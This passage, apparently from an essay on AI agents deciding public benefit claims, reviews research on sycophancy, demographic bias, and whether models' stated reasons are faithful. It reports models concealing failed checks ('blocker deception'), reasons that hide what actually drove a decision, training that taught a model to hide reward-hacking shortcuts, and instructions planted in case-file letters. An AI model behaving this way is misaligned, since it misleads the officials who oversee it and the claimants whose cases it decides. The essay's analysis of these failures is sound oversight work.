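*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) simulated conversations of this kind. The models were given tasks they could do when they had all the instructions at once, but received the instructions over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models' best results were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst results grew considerably. The models tended to make assumptions early, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on it even when later messages didn't fit.

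Forming a view too early is a particularly bad fault in a hearing. An official who does so after the claimant's first sentence, and interprets everything else to fit that view, has hardly heard the claimant, and lawyers would call this prejudgment.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026) argues that the models in the 2025 test had enough ability but misread what the users meant. The simulated users in that test were passive and did not correct a model's wrong assumptions. When the researchers added a step that rewrites the user's messages to express what the user wants, a range of models recovered much of the lost performance.

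Both findings are relevant to a benefits office, since many claimants are passive too. Someone who is anxious or writing in a second language may well leave an agent's wrong assumption uncorrected. The rewriting step suggests a remedy, in which the agent combines everything Ms A has written into a single statement before anyone weighs it. She would have to see and confirm that statement, because a mistaken rewrite would otherwise attribute to her things she did not say. Newer models may also need this step less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements during a task without dropping the original request, whereas earlier models sometimes dropped it.

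### Good arguments and mere insistence

An agent could break the rule against fettering discretion by ignoring a new argument. It could also change its view for anybody who complains often enough, which would favor persistent claimants over timid ones. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In older tests, merely asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

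Many of those tests counted only how often a model changed its answer, so they did not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in. Huang and Zhang (2026) separated the two in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Starting with a question and an answer the model had committed to, they added one scripted line of pushback and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without it. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven frontier models. Where a question had a true answer, one model worked it out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working.

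Some objections asserted the opposite answer and others only challenged the one given, and a model's ranking on one type was almost unrelated to its ranking on the other. Models changed their answers several times more often on questions where they were already close to undecided. When they had to answer yes or no, pressure also pushed them towards "no". After an objection, an agent asked "Should this benefit stop?" might therefore reach a different result from one asked "Should this benefit continue?"

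*Room to Reconsider* (2026) traces some of the trouble to short replies. When a model cannot finish its reasoning, its rates of giving in to pushback and of correcting itself rise and fall together, so training or prompting that suppresses one also suppresses the other. With enough room to reason, the two rates no longer move together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The paper recommends reporting both rates and checking where the gains from pushback equal the losses.

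Some invented figures show why. Suppose an agent's provisional view is right in 90 cases out of 100, and everyone objects. If it abandons 5% of its correct views and corrects half of its mistakes, it loses 4.5 correct decisions and gains 5, so the objections help slightly. If it starts with 95 correct views, it loses 4.75 and gains 2.5, so the objections make its decisions worse. The more accurate the provisional views are, the more reliably the agent must resist weak objections for hearings to improve its decisions. An agency could not respond by hearing fewer people, though, because the duty to hear does not depend on whether hearings improve accuracy.

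*Not One Belief* (2026) found less encouraging results for short factual answers. Empty challenges made models drop correct answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions repaired wrong ones. Almost all of the persuasive effect came from the alternative answer the user proposed. These results probably differ from those in *Room to Reconsider* because of the kind of question, since thinking for longer lets a model redo a calculation but not recall a fact it never learned.

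Ms A's dispute is mostly factual. If she writes only "that's wrong", the agent has nothing to reconsider, and if she confidently names a different address, it may believe her too easily. In either case the agent should recheck the address history and decide from the record and her explanation whether to change its provisional view. A test closer to the duty to hear would therefore count how often an agent goes back to the file after an objection. Existing sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test script. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark SycEval, points out that each benchmark fixes the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer. A vendor's single sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence of how its agent will treat claimants.

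The agent also has to make its disagreement clear, or the claimant will not know there is anything left to answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models responded to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, they tended in all five languages to bury the correction in affirming and indirect phrases. A study with 300 people found that the structure and wording of a correction were related to how well it changed what they believed. An agent might thank Ms A for explaining about her move, say that moving is stressful, and mention in passing that the agency's records show no change of address. She could easily take this for agreement and never send the proof that would have won her case.

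### Medical cases and benefit files

The most impressive results on step-by-step inquiry come from medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes an earlier version of the company's simulation, in which the system starts with a short description of the patient and has to request everything else, and each test adds to an estimated bill. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports the latest results, which also appeared in Science in October. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and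 physicians 47%.

In MediQ, an older medical test that Afane and colleagues cite, models prompted to ask questions performed 11% worse than when they gave an immediate diagnosis. Most of the progress since then seems to come from better models. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Microsoft's own data show much of the gain came from stronger underlying models, with the panel arrangement adding to it. This is useful for a benefits agency, which could buy a strong model more easily than it could build an elaborate system around one.

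The study compared the system with generalists working alone, which somewhat favors the system, because specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, as Park (2026) notes in a report for the Korean site iNews24, citing TechCrunch. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), a simulation also cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, on a study with real patients.

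Like a doctor making a diagnosis, a benefits investigator starts with an incomplete story and several possible explanations, and has to choose the next check. Ms A may never have received the letter, may have received it and forgotten, or may have been too ill to come. Looking up whether the letter was returned is quick and would distinguish fairly well between the first explanation and the others. Asking her doctor takes longer and matters only for the last. An agent that chooses medical tests sensibly can very likely do the same with these checks.

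However, every case in the medical benchmark has a known diagnosis, so a system never has to conclude that the evidence is insufficient, the step at which the systems in Colorado's test cases failed. The simulated patient's answers also come from a case report, while a claimant and a former employer may contradict each other and both have money at stake. Some questions that officials must answer have no hidden correct answer. For example, whether Ms A had a "good reason" depends partly on a judgment about what one can reasonably expect of people who move house.

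The law also constrains how an investigator uses what it finds. If the agent learns from the housing office that she never told it about her move, the agency must normally let her respond before relying on this. It must also look for facts in her favour. When no further check can settle a question, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The agency may, for example, have to prove that it sent the letter. MAI-DxO's score measures none of this, so although it is strong evidence that an agent can choose inquiries well, it is much weaker evidence that one can investigate fairly.

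None of these experiments used real administrative files. Afane and colleagues came closest, because their cases followed guidance that Colorado officials use, but they invented the cases and list testing on real records as future work. An invented case states that the claimant moved on 3 May, while a real file might contain a form with an unreadable date, a note of a phone call that mentions "new flat", and a landlord's letter that gives a different month. Accuracy on invented cases may therefore overstate accuracy on real ones, though nobody can say by how much without testing real files.

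### Checks that failed

An investigator's report should also mention the checks that didn't work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of two models released in November 2026, reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers don't want. But in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

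Suppose Ms A's agent tries to open the log of returned mail and the log fails to load. The agent still writes that "there is no record that the letter came back". This is true in a narrow sense, but it implies that the agent checked the log. The official who signs the letter has no reason to doubt it, and the investigation would look proper to a court reading the file. Ms A could hardly challenge the finding, because she can't know that the log was never checked.

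Deciding on a file that leaves out failed searches is worse than deciding on one with an obvious gap, because the official can follow up a gap they can see. The omissions also undermine the checklist method that worked in the Colorado study, which depends on the model accurately reporting which requirements the file does not address. An agency that knows its agent sometimes leaves out failed searches could hardly argue, under the Tameside case, that it was reasonable to rely on the agent's report alone.

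Part of the problem can be solved simply by having the ordinary software that carries out the agent's requests attach a list of failed requests to the draft, whatever the agent wrote. The official would then see that the log of returned mail had not loaded. The list would not reveal that a log had opened normally but lacked the relevant week, so the official would still depend on the agent to notice and mention such gaps.

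## Experiments on impartiality

An agent could check every record in Ms A's file, report every failed search, and still treat her worse than a man with the same story. That would breach the duty of impartiality, which also forbids having a personal stake, prejudging a case or appearing biased.

A model's supplier might have a stake in its decisions even though the model has none. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction partly because the mayor who tried the case received extra pay only when he convicted. If an agency paid a software company for each benefit stopped, the company would have a similar interest in how the model behaves.

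Researchers can measure prejudgment and unequal treatment by running cases through a model. Whether the arrangement looks biased depends on those results, who wrote the agent's instructions, and what else the agent did in the case.

### Changing one detail in a file

The usual test of equal treatment comes from studies of employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers responded at very different rates to invented résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded white or Black. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model by changing the name, sex, nationality or dialect in a case file and running both versions many times. If the outcomes differ by more than the model's ordinary variation, the change caused the difference.

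*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compared two versions of 3,000 short decision scenarios in ten high-stakes fields. One version might feature James Smith with a degree from MIT, and the other Jamal Washington with a degree from a state university. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, changed their decision in 1.1% to 1.3% of cases. At an agency that handles a million claims a year, even this low rate would mean more than 11,000 changed results. The rate does not show which group gained, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Some may also be justified, since an employer might reasonably care where someone studied.

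*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that names are an imprecise tool because a name rarely indicates only one thing. "Jamal" may suggest a race, a religion, an age and a social class at once. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, separated some of these effects. In one version, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became Keisha, a 59-year-old man. In another, only her name changed, to Aaliyah. The audit left out pregnancies and prostate complaints because sex is medically relevant to them. A benefits agency running a similar test would have to leave out maternity claims for the same reason.

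Some models favour historically disadvantaged groups, which is still unequal treatment of people with identical files. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job candidates and found that only one favoured white-sounding names. That model also favoured male names, while models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female ones. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer yes or no to requests in English and Dutch. When the text explicitly stated the person's traits, both models favoured women, African Americans and younger people. People of 65 did worse than people of 25 or 45, which would matter to an agency that pays pensions.

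Bias also depends on how clear the case is. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, ran 11 models on pairs of emergency calls that differed in the person's religious appearance, gender or race. The models were systematically biased when the seriousness of the call was unclear, but the bias largely disappeared when the content of the call settled the priority. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and race bias was stronger in English. An agency that tested its agent only on straightforward files in one language could therefore easily miss this bias. Ms A's file is unclear in this way, because the result may depend on whether the decision-maker believes her.

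Researchers seem to have run few impartiality experiments on asylum or licence decisions. The closest study is *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which had models choose between immigration applicants. Most nationalities made no statistically significant difference, but the models slightly favoured women, even though GPT-3.5 answered in an interview for the study that gender should not influence immigration decisions.

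For benefits, the closest test is in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, where Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether the way people write changes a model's answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and added the same questions to the end of each. One was whether a person in stated circumstances qualified for a particular U.S. government benefit. The question contained every fact needed, and eligibility did not depend on gender, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. But Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men.

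The design has weaknesses, because some people may have stated their gender in the conversation and the sudden change of subject is artificial. Effects can also be consistent but small. In the study's salary questions, for example, the largest average gap was just over $400. Even so, the result complicates the duty to hear, because the more Ms A explains in her own words, the more clues her text contains about who she is.

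Hiding her name and sex would therefore only partly help. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far race and gender moved models' answers, then tested this kind of remedy. For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 3.85 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even chance of approval into about 98%. A model that is already nearly certain can shift that far without changing its decision, but the answers were also systematically more favourable to some groups. An agency could go further and have one copy of the model restate Ms A's account in neutral language for another copy to decide on, but the decision would then depend on the restatement.

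### Bias in a summary

The best evidence on summaries comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used a London council's real notes on 617 older people. He made a male and a female version of each note, checked that they matched sentence by sentence, and had four models summarise both versions at six lengths. He left out notes that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

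Meta's Llama 3 produced no significant differences between men and women, while Google's Gemma, from the same year, produced many. The table shows how many times some terms appeared in Gemma's summaries.

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
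| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

The gap in health words is only about 5%, but some summaries differed a great deal. One man was described as going into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman with the same notes was described as having "health complications". Another man was summarised as having a complex medical history, and his female counterpart as a 78-year-old lady living alone in a town house. In about 1.6 million checks across all four models, Rickman found only 18 medical terms that the models had invented, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma omitted about women.

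Councils allocate care according to need, so an official who read these summaries could treat women worse without being biased. Rickman did not measure what care people received, and he used short notes and small models from 2024. Still, his results show that an agent that only assists can cause unequal treatment, which Canada's approach in Haghshenas would probably miss.

Gemma's word choices differed more by gender than those of two models from 2019, so newer models were not always more impartial here. An agency would have to test the specific model it meant to buy.

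### Sympathy and precedent

Paired files show whether a model treats people alike, but to learn whether it does better than a person would, researchers need both to decide the same case. In *Judge AI*, first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a model a case that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes by supplying an army that committed them. Some versions of the case included a precedent that supported the conviction, and others included one that pointed to acquittal. The general either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal. His attitude after the war was not supposed to matter legally.

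The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unpleasant general than that of the sympathetic one, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o followed the precedent, and its decisions did not depend on whether the general was sympathetic. When he was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most judges in that situation overturned it.

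Posner and Saran tested four newer models that could take in all the documents at full length, each at two settings. A sympathy effect appeared in four of the eight runs, and in one of those it worked against the sympathetic general. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathy cues because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the cues appeared only in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

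GPT-4o did show something like prejudgment, upholding the conviction about three-quarters of the time even when the precedent pointed to acquittal. Posner and Saran think it may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold the decision below. An AI agent reviewing Ms A's case might similarly be biased towards upholding the decision to stop her benefit.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 and the other had no cap. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs and Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were correct 50% of the time. Sympathy for one of the parties had no significant effect on the judges or on any model.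 The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%.

The real gap between GPT-5 and the judges is probably smaller than the measured gap. The judges had only 50 minutes, and one of the two legal tests left room for discretion, so some of their "errors" may have been reasonable judgments.

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the models are better judges. In the war crimes case, law students also followed precedent and ignored sympathy, but few people would prefer a student to decide their appeal. The argument for strict rule-following is stronger for an official deciding a benefit claim than for an appeal judge, because the official has less authority to develop the law. But sympathetic facts are sometimes legally relevant. Serious illness might explain why Ms A missed her review, and an agent that ignored it would decide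 her case wrongly while scoring well on a test of indifference to sympathy. A good test therefore needs some pairs in which the changed detail should alter the result.

### Order, length and text aimed at the model

The order, length and spelling of the documents in a file should not affect the outcome either. When Zheng and colleagues tested models as graders of chatbot answers in 2023, some preferred whichever answer came first, and models tended to favour longer answers even when these were no better. Those models are old, and grading chatbot answers is not the same as deciding claims. Similar biases could still harm claimants, because an agency's file typically opens with the agency's own account, which is long and well written. Ms A's reply might be four lines at the end, with spelling mistakes. An agency can test for this by running the case again with her reply first, or with the spelling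 corrected.

A document can also contain text addressed to the model, such as a request to decide in the sender's favour. An official would find this odd and ignore it, but a model receives its instructions and the documents as one body of text, and may act on a sentence in a letter as if the agency had written it. People who knew this could gain an advantage over those who did not, and an employer or landlord whose letter is in the file could use it against the claimant. The agency cannot refuse to read such letters, because the duty to hear covers the rest of their contents. It can limit what the agent is able to do without approval, and have an official read the original whenever a document seems to contain instructions to the model.

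### Instructions from one side

The agency that pays Ms A's benefit, and that would oppose her in an appeal, also writes the agent's instructions. Officials also follow their agency's guidance, and the law accepts that. But small changes in wording can affect a model in unintended ways. When Posner and Saran had GPT-4o assess the war crimes conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, it disagreed with the conviction much more often when the precedent pointed to acquittal. Sympathy also began to affect its answers, but in the wrong direction: it agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic. When they instead told it to take sympathy into account, it still ignored sympathy and no longer followed the precedent to any significant degree.

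GPT-5 was more consistent in the car accident case and reached the same results under a reworded prompt. That case had a fairly clear legal answer, so the results are weak evidence of how wording would affect its decisions in a dispute over credibility.

An instruction to treat late explanations with suspicion would be prejudgment, whoever applied it. The prejudgment would be easier to prove against an agent than against human officials, because the agent's instruction is written down and a court could order the agency to produce it. English law already gives claimants some protection against hidden rules. In Lumba (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one.

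### How much human adjudicators disagree

A claimant could reasonably ask whether an agent's inconsistency is worse than the variation between human officials. The best-known figures on that variation come from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that among Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants, the rate of granting asylum ranged from 9% to 81%.

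Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, argue that comparing judges' grant rates exaggerates their disagreement. Judges may receive different kinds of cases, and grant rates do not reveal agreement. Two judges who each grant half of the same cases might agree on all of them or on none. Nobody can observe agreement directly because each case goes to one judge. Using applications filed between 2007 and 2014, they compared each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same case. They estimate that two such judges would agree about 78% of the time. The data alone would allow anything from 63% to 88%, and the 78% depends on an assumption about how much the evidence missing from the records influenced the judges.

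Even on this estimate, more than one applicant in five would have had a different result from another judge. The method may also overstate how consistent the courts are. Only about 40% of the cases ended in a grant or a denial, and the study counts the rest, such as withdrawn and abandoned applications, as "not granted". Judges who refuse nearly every applicant also agree with each other in nearly every case, so some of the courts with the lowest grant rates score highest for consistency.

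Models have been inconsistent too. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers to the same legal dispute, and some models were unstable on up to half of the questions. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same result every time in the car accident case. Current models are therefore probably more consistent than human adjudicators where the law is clear. An asylum claim that depends on whether to believe the applicant would be a much harder test.

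### One agent that investigates and decides

Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, and then called a hearing at which it would decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but in Withrow v. Larkin (1975) the U.S. Supreme Court held that having the same body investigate and decide a case does not in itself breach due process. The Court presumed that adjudicators are honest, so a challenger must show that the risk of prejudgment is too high, given "psychological tendencies and human weakness". It added that there would be a serious problem if the board's first view of the facts in practice ruled out fair consideration later.

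This presumption, like the one in the last Morgan case, gives no reason to trust a model. There is also evidence of the problem the Court described, since the models Laban and colleagues tested tended to stick to their early answers. An agent that spent an hour building the case against Ms A might likewise stick to its early conclusions when it weighs her reply.

The agency could have a fresh copy of the model decide, giving it the evidence and her reply but not the first copy's conclusions. The fresh copy would remember nothing of the investigation, whereas a human board could not forget its own. But both copies would have the same training, so if the first tended to doubt people who miss appointments, the second probably would too. An official or another company's model would be a better check on that.

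### One model behind every decision

Officials have different prejudices, and some of these cancel out across a large agency. This doesn't help a person who gets a hostile official, but it limits the harm to any one group. A single model repeats its bias in every case. If it refused women two percentage points more often than men with the same files, 100,000 decisions, half of them about women, would include about 1,000 extra refusals.

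Officials may also share a prejudice, which comparing them with each other would not expose, as Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge. Using several models would not always solve the problem either. Kearney and colleagues found that their two models mostly leaned the same way on medical and political questions but in opposite directions on legal ones. Posner and Saran object that people with varied experience and convictions disagree in useful ways, and that one model might not reproduce that variety.

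On the other hand, a single bias is easier to find and correct than hundreds of different ones, and English law already expects public bodies to look for bias. In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Ms A could not check for bias herself, because her letter might look fair and a two-point gap would show up only in thousands of other people's files.

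## Experiments on whether an agent's stated reasons are its real reasons

Under the duty to give reasons, the reasons in Ms A's letter must be adequate, meaning that she can understand them, that they are sound in law and that they answer her point about the old address. They should also be faithful, meaning that they match what produced the decision. Suppose the agent writes that the agency's records show no change of address. This may be true, relevant and clearly put. But if the agent would have believed the same story from someone who spelled better, the records were not the whole reason, and Ms A could not tell that from the letter.

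Lawyers can judge whether a letter is adequate by reading it alongside the file. Finding out whether the letter gives the agent's real reasons takes experiments, because a letter that misstates them can still read very well.

### Adequate reasons

The obvious way to test adequacy is to have experienced adjudicators assess a mix of decisions by officials and models, without telling them which is which. Nobody seems to have published such a test for decisions like Ms A's, or measured how often current models invent sources when writing them.

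*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) offers the nearest evidence. It tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The examining committee marked the written test, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, while the committee listed many legal and logical weaknesses. Current models would surely write better answers, but the disagreement between the markers is still a warning to any agency that plans to have one model grade another's letters, since the 2025 grader mostly rewarded good presentation.

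A more practical test is whether acting on the stated reasons helps the applicant. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, ran this test on seven sets of rules, including the American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. An ordinary program applied the rules, and a model then explained each refusal. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could have lived in, either of which was enough to disqualify it. A small Google model correctly explained that the assets were too high but didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused because of the home.

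Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations of refusals from 20 models and counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, gave a useful explanation 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest models did so 23% to 70% of the time. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%.

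Checking whether the cited reason was true did not expose the problem, because the reason usually was true. Three models acting as graders gave 84% to 89% of the explanations four or five out of five for correctness, and whether an explanation was useful made little difference to its score. The graders were much better at telling useful explanations from useless ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, then rated the useful explanation higher about 97% of the time.

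Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal improved the results of all 14 models that had much room to improve. But the test is lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would make the application succeed, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar V also had 13 models write directly to the applicant, and a program made exactly the changes they proposed. The application then succeeded in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

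If Ms A had also failed to return a form, a letter that mentioned only the missed review would lead her to argue about her address while the missing form still blocked her payment. Her actual dispute is harder to test this way, because a program can compute whether assets exceed a limit but not whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment.

### Planting a hint

Most current models write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. An agency may be able to store that text, but Ms A would normally receive only the letter. Researchers therefore look for faithful reasons both in the working and in the final answer. Their most common test has four steps:

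1. They put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option. Nothing else changed, so the hint very probably caused the move.
4. They check whether the model's text mentions the hint. The share of cases in which it does is the model's faithfulness rate.

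In a benefits file, the hint might be a colleague's note calling Ms A a time-waster. If the note changes the decision but the letter discusses only the address records, she has no chance to respond to what really counted against her.

Anthropic researchers ran the test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports the results in *Lie to Me*. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence of faithfulness. After training taught models to exploit the hints more often, they mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

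Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 again. The rates at which the models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on who had trained the model and how than on its size. The lowest rate for any kind of hint, 35.5%, was for hints that appealed to an answer the model had supposedly given before. This is a concern for internal reviews, in which an agent would see the agency's first decision. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of judging whether a text acknowledged the hint gave rates almost 13 percentage points apart on the same cases.

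In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the model's written reasoning with its answer in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a misleading hint.

| Hint mentioned in the working | Hint mentioned in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| No | No | 11.8% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |

An agency that keeps only its letters would therefore discard most of the evidence about what influenced them. The hint appeared only in the working in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, against 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Young detected mentions by searching for words such as "professor", which misses paraphrases, and a model's text can mention a professor without stating that the professor's view determined the answer.

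Many of the omissions are also less serious because the answer gave no reasons at all, rather than false ones. The questions were multiple choice, and the most common pattern was long working followed by a single letter. A benefits letter has to contain reasons, so the rarer cases in which a model made some up are more relevant. In one question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1's working supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. The answer defended D with a plausible theory about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the working.

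Models behaved similarly when grading other texts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels on summaries that models were grading, and the models' explanations often rationalised the result. More structured instructions reduced this significantly, but the experiment covered only summaries.

### Taking a fact away

Planting a hint shows whether a model discloses an influence, but not whether it also cites influences that made no difference, which would be just as misleading in a letter. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors in *Did the Model Use That?*. They asked a model a question together with a user's suggested answer, and required it to end with a line naming whatever it had relied on. Then they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion had made the difference if the model gave the suggested answer at most once in those four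 tries, and had not mattered if it gave that answer at least three times.

Nine of eleven frontier models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The other two named it more often, but also in too many cases where it hadn't changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of the cases where it had changed the answer and 65% of those where it hadn't, so its statement is almost worthless as evidence of whether the suggestion had an effect. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better, with 55% and 23%.

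Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the fault through training. They scored a model on both kinds of case, so that guessing would earn 50%. After training to acknowledge influences in its working, a small Qwen model scored 74% on its working but still only 50% on its final statement. Training the final statement directly raised that score to 86%. The training worked for several kinds of influence, including some that it had not covered, but barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An agency's own instructions reach its agent through the system prompt. If they told the agent to distrust late explanations, its letters might well not mention this even after such training.

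These were mostly trivia questions with short answers. An experiment on money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), is closer to the case files officials handle. The researchers removed pieces of evidence and checked whether the system's rationale and citations changed accordingly. A system that only looked up documents and explained itself scored 0.57, while one that also tested its explanations against altered versions of the case scored 0.76. The system's design therefore matters, but even with the better design, a good deal of the evidence played a different part in the explanation than in the decision.

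Removing one fact at a time can miss real reasons. Suppose the missed review and the missing form were each enough to stop Ms A's benefit. Removing either fact from the file changes nothing, because the other still blocks the payment. A tester might conclude that neither reason was real, although a letter giving both would be faithful. The public housing family is in the same position. A tester therefore has to remove the facts together as well as separately.

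### Training can make reasons less faithful

An agency that reads its agent's written reasoning will eventually find something embarrassing, such as a remark about a claimant's spelling, and might be tempted to train the agent not to write such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did something similar by accident. During a training run, a penalty meant for a model's behaviour also applied to its written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which were ways of earning a good grade without properly doing the task.

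According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

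This run was small and not part of any product, so it does not show how the released Gemini models behave. It does show that the written reasoning can become cleaner while the conduct gets worse. The agency would do better to leave the remark about spelling in place and investigate it by correcting the spelling in a batch of files and checking whether the decisions change.

Reasoning may be incomplete even when nobody has penalised it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler text with no useful working in it before they answered. On one task this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 46% to 57%, so the model must have been doing useful processing that it never wrote down. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, correctly observes more generally that no one can trace parts of a model's output to parts of its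 input with certainty, but courts rarely need certainty. If an agent stops the benefit in 95 of 100 runs with the colleague's note in the file and in 10 of 100 without it, most judges would probably accept that the note influenced the decision.

### Officials rationalise too

Defenders of AI agents can reply that people also invent reasons afterwards, and psychological evidence supports this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of these shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

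Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

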